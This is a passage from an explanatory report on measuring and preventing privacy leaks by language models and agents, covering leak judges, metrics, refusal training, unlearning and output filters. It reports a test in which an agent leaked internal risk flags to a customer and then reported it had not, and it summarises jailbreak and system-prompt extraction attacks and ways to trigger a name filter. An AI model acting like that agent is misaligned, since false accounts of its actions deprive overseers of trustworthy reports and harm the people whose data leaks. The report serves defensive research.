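Testers avoid much of this uncertainty by planting the secrets themselves, as the pool's engineers did with Ilse. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 simulated situations in which one agent holds a person's information and another asks for it. Each situation has one to three items that the recipient is allowed to have and one to three that the recipient is not. Each item has an identifier, such as a number or a title, that makes it easy to recognise in a message.

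A program can search the replies for the exact text of each secret, but it will miss secrets that are paraphrased, partly revealed or implied. If the pool's assistant tells a caller that Ilse should keep her inhaler within reach, it has disclosed her asthma without using the word. It could also give away the last four digits of her number, or say that it can't discuss her medical condition, which confirms that she has one. Searching for a short secret can also flag harmless replies. For example, a search for the room number 12 will flag a message about checking out by 12 o'clock.

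Checking replies against the list of planted items also misses private facts that the assistant infers. If the assistant works out from the lesson times that Ilse's house is empty on Tuesdays and says so, the reply is not counted as a leak. The judge also needs to know who received each message, because telling the instructor about Ilse's asthma is correct.

With agents, testers must also decide which outputs to check for leaks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in which an agent handled a refund. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about the company's internal risk flags. It then sent the customer a message listing them, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. A judge that relied on the agent's reasoning or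 report would have missed the leak. For leaks by email, the institutes' judge therefore checked the text that the agent passed to the email tool.

### A language model as judge

Many researchers now use a language model as the judge because it can recognise a paraphrase and consider who receives the information. Wen and colleagues gave their judge the message history and asked it which planted items had leaked. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (Zhang and Yang, 2025), a model checked whether each action by the agent holding the data contained any sensitive item. The model agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of 200 randomly chosen actions.

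Baek and colleagues got similar results by asking narrow questions. They tested three agents on 12 ordinary tasks, such as taking on new employees and answering customers, and wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They preferred criteria based on facts, such as whether an email contained an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), to ones that required judgement, such as whether it contained "sensitive information". People who checked a sample of the verdicts agreed with the judge on 405 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs (99.3%) and 390 of 408 in Korea's (95.6%).

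A small error rate per criterion adds up over a whole task. In Singapore's sample, the judge and the human agreed on every criterion in only 91.7% of runs. Most disagreements were about how to interpret a criterion, not about what had happened. In one case, an agent had to summarise a list of software problems and leave out the sensitive details. It read only the titles, so it never saw those details. The judge gave it credit for protecting them, while the human marked the criterion as not applicable.

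An agent that breaks down early has no opportunity to leak. Baek and colleagues excluded inapplicable criteria from the safety score and reported how many there were. In one set of Korean runs, 19.1% of an agent's safety criteria were inapplicable, so its safety score of 80.2% leaves out nearly a fifth of the risks that the test was meant to cover.

Judges can also err more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour their own output, and a case in which two kinds of judge often mistook an older Claude model's style of refusal for a harmful answer. A judge that agrees closely with people on one agent may therefore agree less on another.

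### Dividing the verdict into questions

Judging is harder when there are no planted secrets and the replies are strange. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 125,000 replies from five models to jailbreak prompts that asked for 70 types of personal information about 50 people, most with names from the Enron emails. Guard models and general language models judged the replies, and they often disagreed.

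Some judges misread the text. One reply was in Base64, which encodes ordinary text as a string of letters and digits. It decoded to "Aladdin:open sesame", but several judges said it contained a woman's taxpayer number, and one gave the digits. In other cases the judges understood the reply but disagreed about what counts as a leak. When a model wrote that a man's loan number was "[REDACTED]", some judges passed the reply because it contained no number, and others flagged it because the model had gone along with the request.

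Nakka and colleagues' alternative, PrivacyEvalClaw, is an agent that investigates a reply before judging it, using 33 tools that include guard models, decoders and detectors for names and numbers. The agent forms a first view, decodes the reply if necessary, and uses the tools to check whatever is still in doubt. If their results conflict, it can call another tool that compares those results with the actual text. One tool that has found a real disclosure can outweigh several that missed it, because the agent doesn't decide by majority vote.

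The agent also puts narrow questions to a language model. These vary from case to case, but many of them deal with three points:

- **Does the reply disclose a concrete fact?** A bank account number counts, but a placeholder or a repetition of the user's own words doesn't.
- **Is the person real?** A name in a science-fiction story may belong to a character, or the story may attach private details to somebody who exists.
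- **Does the reply help someone obtain private information?** Instructions for getting a named man's visa number can do so without including the number.

The final report has separate labels for disclosure, assistance and refusal. These would help classify the reply in Sherman's test, in which ChatGPT gave no address but named ten companies that might sell one. The reply could count as assistance without disclosure, and a developer could decide separately how to handle assistance and disclosure.

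To check the disclosure label, people labelled 350 replies, of which 218 contained a disclosure. The table compares their labels with the judges'. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 12 guard models | 50.69% | −0.022 |
| Best single guard model | 69.21% | 0.343 |
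| Majority vote of five language models | 70.36% | 0.336 |
| Best single language model (Qwen3-8B) | 80.34% | 0.599 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.5-27B | 81.07% | 0.626 |
| PrivacyEvalClaw with Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.43% | 0.708 |

The guard models' majority vote was less accurate here than marking every reply as a disclosure, which would have been right 62% of the time. Votes did badly in general, probably because the judges made some of the same mistakes.

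The case for the investigating agent is weaker than its top score suggests. With Qwen3.5-27B, it scored less than one percentage point higher than a much smaller model that read each reply once. The larger gain came with Qwen3.6-Plus, but the comparison doesn't include that model without the tools, so most of the gain may come from the better model. With Qwen3.5-27B, the investigation also cost about 2.6 cents per reply, nearly 15 times as much as asking the same model directly. Judging all 125,000 replies this way would cost about $3,300 instead of $220.

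Nakka and colleagues also had GPT-5.4-mini compare PrivacyEvalClaw's complete reports with those of simpler versions. It rated PrivacyEvalClaw better overall in 83% of comparisons with the same model without tools. But against a version that lacked only the guard models, it rated the quality of the outcome higher for the simpler version in 34% of comparisons and for the full version in 24%. The guard models seem to have improved the verdict less than the explanation, which is still useful to an engineer who has to check a disputed case.

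PrivacyEvalClaw's disclosure label covers any concrete value that a reply links to a person, whether or not it is accurate, while Makhlouf and colleagues' verified count would exclude an invented address. As far as Nakka and colleagues know, the details their prompts asked for were not in the Enron emails, so many of the "disclosures" may be inventions.

Whether to count invented answers as leaks depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out whether a model refuses improper requests, it makes sense to count them, because a model that makes up a bank account number has not refused. Measuring how much real information a model has memorised requires counting only verified values. When a report gives one number without saying whether it includes invented answers, readers can't tell which of these was measured.

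### The measures

Even with a perfect judge, the attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The rate is usually the share of goals achieved, such as obtaining a particular person's address, and a goal may count as achieved if any one of many attempts works. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier study allowed its own method that many attempts per goal, then compared its 89% success rate with 31% for a rival method that got only one attempt.

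One study sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each, with unusually random output settings. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another study, using a different judge, had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same model. For privacy, counting repeated attempts is often realistic, since someone who fails can try again. But two success rates are comparable only if both allow the same number of attempts.

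The leak rate is the share of test conversations in which any protected item gets out. It makes no distinction between an agent that gives up one item after a long argument and one that gives up everything immediately. Zhang and Yang therefore also use leak velocity, which takes account of how early each item leaks:

s = (1/K) × Σ [1 − log lᵢ / (log lᵢ + 1)]

The sum runs over all K sensitive items, and lᵢ is the number of the action in which the agent leaked item i, counting from 1. The expression in brackets simplifies to 1 / (1 + log lᵢ). With natural logarithms, an item that leaks in the first action scores 1, one that leaks in the third scores 0.48, and one that leaks in the tenth scores 0.30. An item that never leaks scores 0. If an agent with two secrets leaks one in its first action and the other in its third, the leak velocity is (1 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.74.

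A late leak harms the data subject as much as an early one, so leak velocity is a poor measure of damage. It is more useful for comparing attacks. An attacker that gets the secret in three actions instead of ten has improved, which the leak rate would not show. Averaged over many conversations, leak velocity cannot exceed the leak rate.

Neither measure penalises an agent for refusing everything. Wen and colleagues use three other measures that also count the information an agent should share. In these, Nₛ and Nᵤ are the numbers of shareable and unshareable items, and nₛ and nᵤ are the numbers of each that the agent shared.

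- Privacy preservation = 1 − nᵤ / Nᵤ
- Helpfulness = nₛ / Nₛ
- Appropriate disclosure = 2nₛ / (nₛ + nᵤ + Nₛ)

Appropriate disclosure is the harmonic mean of helpfulness and the share of disclosed items that were proper to disclose, nₛ / (nₛ + nᵤ). This type of average is low if either value is low.

Suppose Ilse's instructor asks the pool's assistant about her. The instructor is allowed to know about her asthma and swimming level, so those items are shareable, but her mobile number and unpaid bill are protected.

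| What the assistant shares | Privacy preservation | Helpfulness | Appropriate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, swimming level and mobile number | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four items | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Asthma only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

In the first row, appropriate disclosure is 2 × 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.8. Refusing everything scores 0, as intended. But revealing all four items scores the same as revealing only the asthma, even though revealing only the asthma harms nobody's privacy. The assistant that gives away Ilse's number scores highest. A developer who cares more about leaks than about unhelpful answers should therefore look at privacy preservation separately.

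Privacy preservation can mislead too, because it is an average over items. An assistant that leaked one of two protected items in every conversation would score 50% for privacy preservation but have a leak rate of 100%. All these measures also weight every item equally, so leaking Ilse's unpaid bill to a stranger would count as much as leaking her asthma.

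## Training a model to refuse requests for private information

A red-team record with the verdict "leak" shows what the model should not have said. To train on it, the developer also needs the correct reply and a rule for choosing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such rules.

### The rule to be taught

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, the assistant must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Whether information is private depends partly on context, and for public figures the assistant should provide what is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. In one example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, and the assistant gives the contact details of the mayor's office. When the user then asks for the mayor's personal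 mobile number, the assistant declines and offers the office details or help reaching her through official channels.

OpenAI also counts some refusals as violations, such as withholding a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, who want customers to find them. In another example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership asks for the names, home addresses, Social Security numbers and card details of everyone at a company. The assistant should withhold the private details but suggest a better way to approach the company. Because a flat refusal would be a violation here too, the right reply to train on is often a partial answer.

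Under the rule, the assistant should also cite a source for personal data when possible. A citation might have spared Fernando some of his calls. There is an exception for text the user supplies, so the assistant may, for example, translate a letter containing someone's address, but it should not work out an address the letter omits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that a model should never give detailed instructions for violating personal privacy. It is less clear whether that covers the list of ten people-search companies ChatGPT gave Sherman.

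Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. Under one of its firmer rules, Claude should by default never help a business that deploys it to commit clearly illegal acts against users, including privacy violations. That rule protects users, but Ilse and Mr Okafor are people whom users ask about. Their interests fall under individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, which a notice from Anthropic about its training lists among the values that Claude "may need to weigh up". The constitution also treats needless caution as a failure, for example when Claude cites very unlikely harms or assumes bad intent.

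A fixed rule is easier to turn into training examples and tests, but judgement can handle cases that nobody foresaw. With either approach, a chatbot seldom knows who it is talking to, so Anthropic lets the business supply some of the missing context. If the system prompt tells Claude to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public, whatever they say about themselves, Claude should be more careful about claims it can't check. The swimming pool could give its assistant this instruction for phone calls, and a different one for staff who have logged in.

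Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each statement in three sets of published rules. When each developer's own model judged the replies, Anthropic's models followed Anthropic's rules 82% of the time and OpenAI's followed OpenAI's 76% of the time. Google's models scored 64%, but they were tested against rules written for Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022.

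These models are now old, and the scores do not show how often they broke the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to draw a mixture of good and bad replies. Some judges also wrongly marked replies as violations for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for only generic advice. A model trained with such a judge would learn the flaw in the rule's wording along with the rule.

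### From red-team records to training examples

The pool's engineers can start with the record in which a caller asked about Ilse Varga and the assistant mentioned her asthma. They replace the bad reply with one in which the assistant says that it can't discuss other swimmers but can pass on a message. The wording should be the same for a swimmer with no health problems, so that the refusal doesn't reveal whether a swimmer has any. The engineers then add a matching harmless request, in which the instructor asks who may need an inhaler and the assistant names Ilse. They repeat this for many invented swimmers, callers and types of information, because a model trained only on examples about Ilse may not learn to protect anyone else.

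Fine-tuning on these examples lowers the supervised loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

In each of the N examples, xᵢ is the prompt with its context, yᵢ is the desired reply, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. An example adds 2.3 to the sum if that probability is 0.1, and about 0.1 if it is 0.9. The software adjusts the parameters to reduce the average, which makes the desired replies more likely. Real replies are many words long and have far smaller probabilities, but the calculation is the same.

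The harmless twins go into the same sum, so refusing everybody does not give a low loss.

The supervised loss uses only good replies. A preference pair contains a good and a bad reply to the same prompt, so training can also push the model away from a particular mistake. For the caller's question, the better reply withholds everything about Ilse, and the worse one withholds her number but mentions her asthma. For the instructor's question, the better reply names Ilse and the worse one refuses. Training on both pairs penalises leaks and over-refusal.

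Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, uses this loss for each one:

loss = −log σ(β × [log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here y⁺ is the better reply, y⁻ is the worse one, and p₀ is the model before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. At the start p equals p₀, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the better reply and halving that of the worse one reduces the loss to 0.626.

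The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the two replies, so the loss can fall even if the better reply becomes less likely, provided that the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor. This is a good reason to fine-tune on the desired replies first and use preference pairs afterwards.

The judge that chooses the better reply in each pair can be a person, as with Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022, or a language model applying a written rule. Anthropic (2023) began many of its principles with "Choose the response that" for this purpose. Colwell's *What Are The Principles Upon Which The Constitution Of Anthropic’s Claude Is Built?* quotes one on privacy, under which the better reply is the one with the least "personal, private, or confidential information belonging to others". A judge applying only that principle would always favour saying less, even if a clinic's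 assistant were withholding a patient's epilepsy from the neurologist treating it. To apply OpenAI's rule about the mayor, the judge would have to distinguish between two phone numbers for the same person.

Reinforcement learning can replace the preference pairs or follow them. The engineers can make the judge's score reflect how serious each mistake is, for example by adding one point for each item the instructor needs and subtracting five for each item that reaches a stranger. But the model will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If the judge only searches for the word "asthma", a reply that tells the caller about Ilse's inhaler will get a good score.

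### A direct test with system prompts

In *PrivAgent*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether machine-found attacks make good training data for refusal. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to extract system prompts, rather than personal information, from other models. They then fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to reply "Sorry, I cannot respond to the instruction" to prompts that the attacking model had found and some that people had written.

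The researchers then reran four attack methods from scratch against the fine-tuned model, so that it could not succeed just by recognising the old prompts. For each attack on each of 58 new system prompts, they measured how similar ten of the model's replies were to the secret and kept the closest. They also ran the attacks on SecAlign, an existing defence that trains a model on preference pairs.

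| Attack method | Undefended Llama 3.1 8B | After refusal training | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivAgent | 0.718 | 0.063 | 0.085 |
| ReAct-Leak | 0.615 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| PromptFuzz | 0.252 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| PLeak | 0.084 | 0.127 | 0.080 |

Refusal training greatly weakened the two attacks that had worked best. The score for PLeak rose slightly, but that attack had hardly worked before the training. The comparison with the undefended model is approximate because Nie and colleagues name Llama 3.1 as the starting model in their text but Llama 3 above their results. The scores are average similarities, not leak rates, so a low score doesn't rule out an occasional full disclosure.

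Some of the improvement might come from weak attacks. Nie and colleagues report that training the attacker sometimes fails, depending on its random starting point. A target that gives the same refusal every time also offers the attacker little to learn from. The researchers leave attacks designed to defeat such defences for future work.

They also checked how the training affected three ordinary tasks.

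| Task | Refusal training, before and after | SecAlign, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST-2) | 0.905 → 0.905 | 0.855 → 0.543 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD2.0) | 0.513 → 0.459 | 0.116 → 0.125 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.343 → 0.377 | 0.116 → 0.040 |

Refusal training did little damage to these abilities, while SecAlign lost much of its accuracy on two of the tasks and sometimes failed to follow instructions. This does not show that preference pairs are worse than supervised examples, because the SecAlign model started from a base version of Llama 3, which had only been pre-trained, so its scores were lower from the beginning. The tasks also do not measure over-refusal, since a model could solve every mathematics problem and still refuse harmless questions about what it can do.

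A system prompt is also simpler to protect than most personal information. If a company wants to keep its system prompt secret, the model can give almost every user the same refusal. The pool's assistant, however, should disclose Ilse's asthma to the instructor but not to the caller, so the same training would make it wrongly refuse the instructor. To test the protection of personal information properly, researchers would need to include people who are entitled to an answer and then regenerate the attacks. They should also try attacks from unrelated systems, since the model that Diao and colleagues trained to refuse resisted familiar attacks much better than unfamiliar ones.

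### Refusing by name

Sometimes a person wants a chatbot to stop answering questions about them. European data protection law gives people a right to erasure, but retraining a large model without one person's data is very expensive. Anthropic says that even correcting a false statement about someone may not always be possible. A cheaper option is to train the finished model to refuse questions that mention the person's name.

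In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called RETURN to test this kind of training. It contains 2,492 real people with Wikipedia pages and 20 questions and answers about each, which GPT-4 wrote from the pages. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct the questions and kept the 466 people for whom it answered at least 80% correctly. They chose about a tenth of these people for protection and left the rest as a comparison group. They used half of each person's questions for training and half for testing.

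Their method, the Name-Aware Unlearning Framework (NAUF), has three parts:

- It pairs each question about a protected person with a refusal that includes the name, using 100 different wordings. An earlier method used replies such as "I don't know", which don't show the model whom it should protect.
- It takes questions about one protected person and swaps in other names. If the new name belongs to someone else under protection, the desired reply is a refusal. If it belongs to someone in the comparison group, the desired reply is whatever the original model would have said.
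- It also trains on questions about the comparison group, either by rewarding the usual answers or by keeping the model's word probabilities close to the original ones.

The swapped questions work like harmless twins, because the same question needs a refusal for one name and an answer for another.

Liu and colleagues calculated two scores, both relative to the original model's accuracy. The forget score is the percentage fall in correct answers about the protected people, and the retain score is the percentage of correct answers about other people that remains.

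| Training | Forget score | Retain score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| NAUF without comparison-group training | 100 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Preference pairs, with usual answers for the others | 32.1 | 81.4 | 56.7 |
| "I don't know", with usual answers for the others | 89.7 | 60.6 | 75.1 |
| NAUF, with usual answers for the others | 81.1 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| NAUF, with word probabilities close to the original | 93.7 | 67.8 | 80.8 |

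The best version of NAUF scored 5.65 points higher on average than the best earlier method. The model's average on five general language tests fell only from 62.5% to 60.8%, but it answered nearly a third fewer questions correctly about people who did not need protection. Training on refusals alone left the model with almost no correct answers about anyone.

Training on preference pairs suppressed only about a third of the answers about protected people. Liu and colleagues tried only one value of β and did not fine-tune on the refusals first, so the result is more a reason not to rely on preference pairs alone than a reason not to use them at all.

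The forget score treats any fall in correct answers as protection, whether the model refuses or gives a false answer, which can be worse for the person than a true one. The people in the dataset are also well known, and many of the facts are harmless, such as who directed a film. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that NAUF can't separate harmless facts from sensitive ones, because it teaches the model to refuse every question about a person.

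Refusing to discuss particular people can reveal something about them. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about every member of a village cricket club except one. A stranger could guess that this member had asked for protection, and might wonder why. The refusal could also suggest that the developer's records contain something about the person, even if the model knows nothing. Refusing the same type of question about everyone would be safer, because a model that won't give any private person's home address singles nobody out.

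Names are also poor identifiers. A model trained to refuse questions about one Matt Novak would also refuse questions about the other Matt Novak in Los Angeles, who may want people to find his business. Every question in RETURN includes the person's name, so the results don't show whether the model would protect someone the user describes without naming.

### Instructing a model instead of training it

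A developer can also write the rule into the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Chen, Mendes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Language Models Be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?* with PrivQA, a set of 4,678 text questions and 2,000 questions about images. In each test, they told the model to protect either a group of people, such as Italian citizens, or a type of information, such as locations. The model had to decline questions covered by the instruction and answer the others.

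Chen and colleagues combined the two aims in a protection score, which is a harmonic mean like appropriate disclosure:

protection score = 2 / (1/sensitivity + 1/specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of protected questions that the model declined, and specificity is the share of other questions that it answered. A model that declined 90% of the protected questions but answered only half of the others would score 64%.

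With a simple instruction, GPT-3.5 scored 33% for protecting groups and 55% for protecting types of information. The researchers then had the model answer the question privately, check the question and answer against the instruction, and decide whether to release the answer. They could also ask the model whether it was sure and let it change its decision. GPT-3.5 scored 62% for protecting groups without being asked this and 74% after being asked up to three times. An older Llama model got worse because it often apologised and reversed a correct decision.

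The staged method protected little-known people less well. GPT-4 declined nearly all the protected questions about the most famous people but only about 60% of those about the most obscure. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from about 80% to 20%. To protect an Italian citizen, the model has to identify the person as Italian, and its training data contains less about obscure people. The model has usually memorised less about them too, which limits the harm, but a chatbot that can search the web may still find their details.

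Simple adversarial inputs defeated these protections. The models are from 2023, and current ones follow instructions much better, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method would work today. But the weakness with obscure people could persist for any rule that depends on personal facts the model doesn't know. A rule against giving out home addresses avoids this problem because the model can apply it without knowing who the person is.

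### What refusal leaves in place

Training a model to refuse changes its replies without removing what it has stored. The supervised and preference losses depend only on the probabilities of replies, so they can become very small while the choir treasurer's number remains in the parameters. Liu and colleagues call their method unlearning, but their test counts correct answers, which does not show that the facts are gone. A request in an unfamiliar form may still get the model to reveal them. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone with the skill can train the model to answer again. Only removing the number can rule this out, ideally before the model learns it.

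A refusal can also come too late. In the *AgentDoxx* tests, models withheld names they had already searched for and found. Such searches may pass clues about the person to another company, so the training examples for an agent should include cases where it declines to search.

Defenders of refusal training can reply that it takes little compute. Liu and colleagues needed only two graphics processors and five passes through a small dataset, far less than training a new model requires. Refusal training is also quick to update. A developer who finds a new type of leak can add examples and start fine-tuning the same week, and can change a written instruction within minutes. Chen and colleagues also note that unlearning is generally hard to reverse, which is a drawback when privacy rules change.

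The case for training a model to refuse, rather than deleting the information, is stronger when the information is not in the model's parameters. The pool's assistant needs the lesson list to do its job, and no developer can delete other people's websites. Even when the model has memorised a fact, deleting it withholds it from everyone. If the engineers remove Ilse's asthma from the list, the caller can't learn about it, but neither can the instructor who may have to find her inhaler. A model trained to refuse can, in principle, tell the instructor but not the caller.

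The experiments provide little evidence that training teaches a model to base its refusals on who is asking. Nie and colleagues taught one refusal for every user, Liu and colleagues protected everything about a person, and Chen and colleagues protected whole groups or types of information. None of them tested the same question with different users. OpenAI's example of the mayor doesn't either, since the same user asks for both numbers.

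## Filtering requests and replies

A persuasive prompt can get an answer even from a model trained to refuse. Developers therefore add filters, separate programs that read the model's input or output. A filter can block a text, mask part of it or send it for a closer check. It can work even when the model fails to refuse, but it also makes mistakes.

### One request, three filters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with web search where a beekeeping club keeps its spare hives. The answer is in the club's minutes, which also give the home address of the member who stores the hives.

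The first filter checks the request before it reaches the model. It could block a request for a named person's home address before the model searches for it. But the request in this example sounds harmless, and the user may only want to borrow a beehive, so the filter lets it through.

The second filter scans the pages that the search returns. It can replace the member's address with a placeholder before the model reads the minutes, so the model can't repeat the address from them, whatever the user asks next. But it may also mask the address of the club's meeting hall, which the club wants people to find.

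The third filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Only this filter can catch details that the model memorised or inferred. It must also check any reasoning that the chatbot shows or stores. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by giving them invented personal details, telling them not to repeat those details, and then asking for them. The models disclosed the details in 52.3% of tests when asked directly, and in 86.3% when told to reason step by step. The paper also compared four filters, ranging from simple patterns to a language model, and found that none was best for every model.

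Chatbots usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks only the complete reply keeps the user waiting, but one that checks during writing may act only after part of an address has appeared. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard filter. One checks complete texts, and the other checks each new piece of a reply but is modestly less accurate.

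| Filter | What it reads | What it returns | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Any text | Strings with a certain format | Unusual formats, and facts with no format, such as a diagnosis |
| Name list | Any text | Whether a listed name occurs | People who share the name, and people described without it |
| Detector of personal information | Any text | Each item found, with its type | Missing context, unfamiliar languages, and no knowledge of who may have the item |
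| Guard model | A prompt, or a prompt and its reply | A verdict such as "unsafe", often with a category | New kinds of attack, and privacy rules it never learned |

### Patterns and name lists

Patterns have the same faults in a filter as in a judge, but a false alarm in a filter blocks a reply instead of distorting a statistic. A 16-digit order number looks like a payment card number. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, note that existing tools often confirm a match by looking for related words nearby. A program can also apply a checksum, a calculation that valid card numbers must satisfy. Simple patterns also miss a lot. Ahrend and colleagues' pattern for phone numbers looked for a plus sign, so it would probably miss a number written without its country code.

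ChatGPT's users discovered a list of blocked names by accident in late November 2024. Any conversation that mentioned "David Mayer" ended abruptly, and 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two American law professors had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a fixed filter on ChatGPT's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's service for developers, so the model could evidently write them.

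The list probably began as a defence against false statements rather than leaks. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed other people's misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. It did not explain why it blocked most of the other names, but said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake. Mind Matters quotes a report that this was an internal privacy tool. OpenAI then unblocked that name, but several others still caused errors, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

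A filter that looks only for a name blocks both false accusations and harmless text such as a class register. Ars Technica notes that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Outsiders could also exploit the filter. One engineer showed that a barely legible name in an image could end a conversation, and a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from reading the page. Requiring a second detail, such as the person's job or town, would have avoided blocking most namesakes.

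### Detectors of personal information

A detector is usually a small model that finds each piece of personal information in a text and labels its type. It uses the surrounding words as well as the information's format. OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter in April 2026. It labels eight types: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For most of these, it is supposed to mark only private people's details. It can run on a laptop, so a clinic could use it without sending patients' messages to another company.

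Published accuracy figures for detectors are usually precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of marked items that are personal information, recall is the share of the personal information that the detector finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In its model card for Privacy Filter, OpenAI (2026) reports an F1 of 0.926 for marking exactly the right passages in a large synthetic dataset, after correcting some of its labels.

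In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) independently tested the detector on 32 sets of texts. The table compares its results on five of these sets with those of Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that combines pattern matching with a name-recognition model, and GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model.

| English texts | Privacy Filter: precision | Recall | F1 | Presidio: F1 | GPT-4o: F1 |
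|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic texts (AI4Privacy) | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Customer support | 0.462 | 0.841 | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Financial documents | 0.638 | 0.490 | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| Medical questions | 0.324 | 0.818 | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |
| Legal questions | 0.314 | 0.814 | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |

On the medical questions, about two-thirds of what Privacy Filter marked counted as mistakes, partly because of how the dataset defines private details. OpenAI notes that the medical and legal dataset labels only details of the person asking the question, so marking the name of the patient's sister counts as a false alarm. When OpenAI fine-tuned the detector on a tenth of that dataset's training examples, its F1 for individual pieces of text rose from 0.545 to 0.962. A clinic that also wants to protect the sister's details would need different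 labels.

Privacy Filter also depends heavily on clues in the surrounding text. OpenAI tested it on simple English examples in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the private item, came after it, or was absent.

| Share of items found | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
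| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |

The result for addresses is worrying because a home address is one of the most dangerous things a chatbot can give a stranger. The detector also missed items with unusual formatting, finding only 67% when the test examples spelled numbers out in words. It struggled too when a text gave an account number a nickname and revealed the number much later.

Results in other languages conflict. Uppala measured an F1 of only 0.03 for people's names in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi, but OpenAI reports 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic. OpenAI used synthetic examples with many types of personal information, while Uppala used general news and encyclopedia text, where many names may belong to public figures whom the detector is supposed to ignore. Neither test is a good substitute for trying the detector on the messages it will process.

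Hsu and Berlin of Cisco show how much the labels alone can change a detector's score. Their detector covers 12 types of structured identifier, such as card, passport and phone numbers. They had a language model relabel 77 public datasets under one set of written definitions, then used the relabeled data to train a model about a tenth the size of Privacy Filter. To compare detectors fairly, they set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one type.

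At that setting, Hsu and Berlin's detector found 92% of the Social Security numbers in the AI4Privacy texts when scored against their labels, but only 24% when the same output was scored against the original labels. Many of the original labels marked a string of digits as a Social Security number although nothing in the sentence indicated what it was. Hsu and Berlin's labels are also open to dispute. In a sample of disagreements over five types of number, the judgments of two other language models matched their labels in only 68% and 72% of cases.

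Privacy Filter found 95% of the phone numbers in the same texts, while Hsu and Berlin's Cisco detector found 90%. The Cisco detector also has no category for names, home addresses or diagnoses, so it would protect Ilse Varga's mobile number but not the fact that she has asthma.

Even a perfect detector couldn't determine whether a disclosure is proper, so the surrounding software must specify who may see each item. *CAMP* (2026) points out that common masking tools also check each message separately. If a user mentions a village in one message, a rare job in the next and an unusual illness in a third, the messages together may identify someone even though no single one does.

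### Guard models

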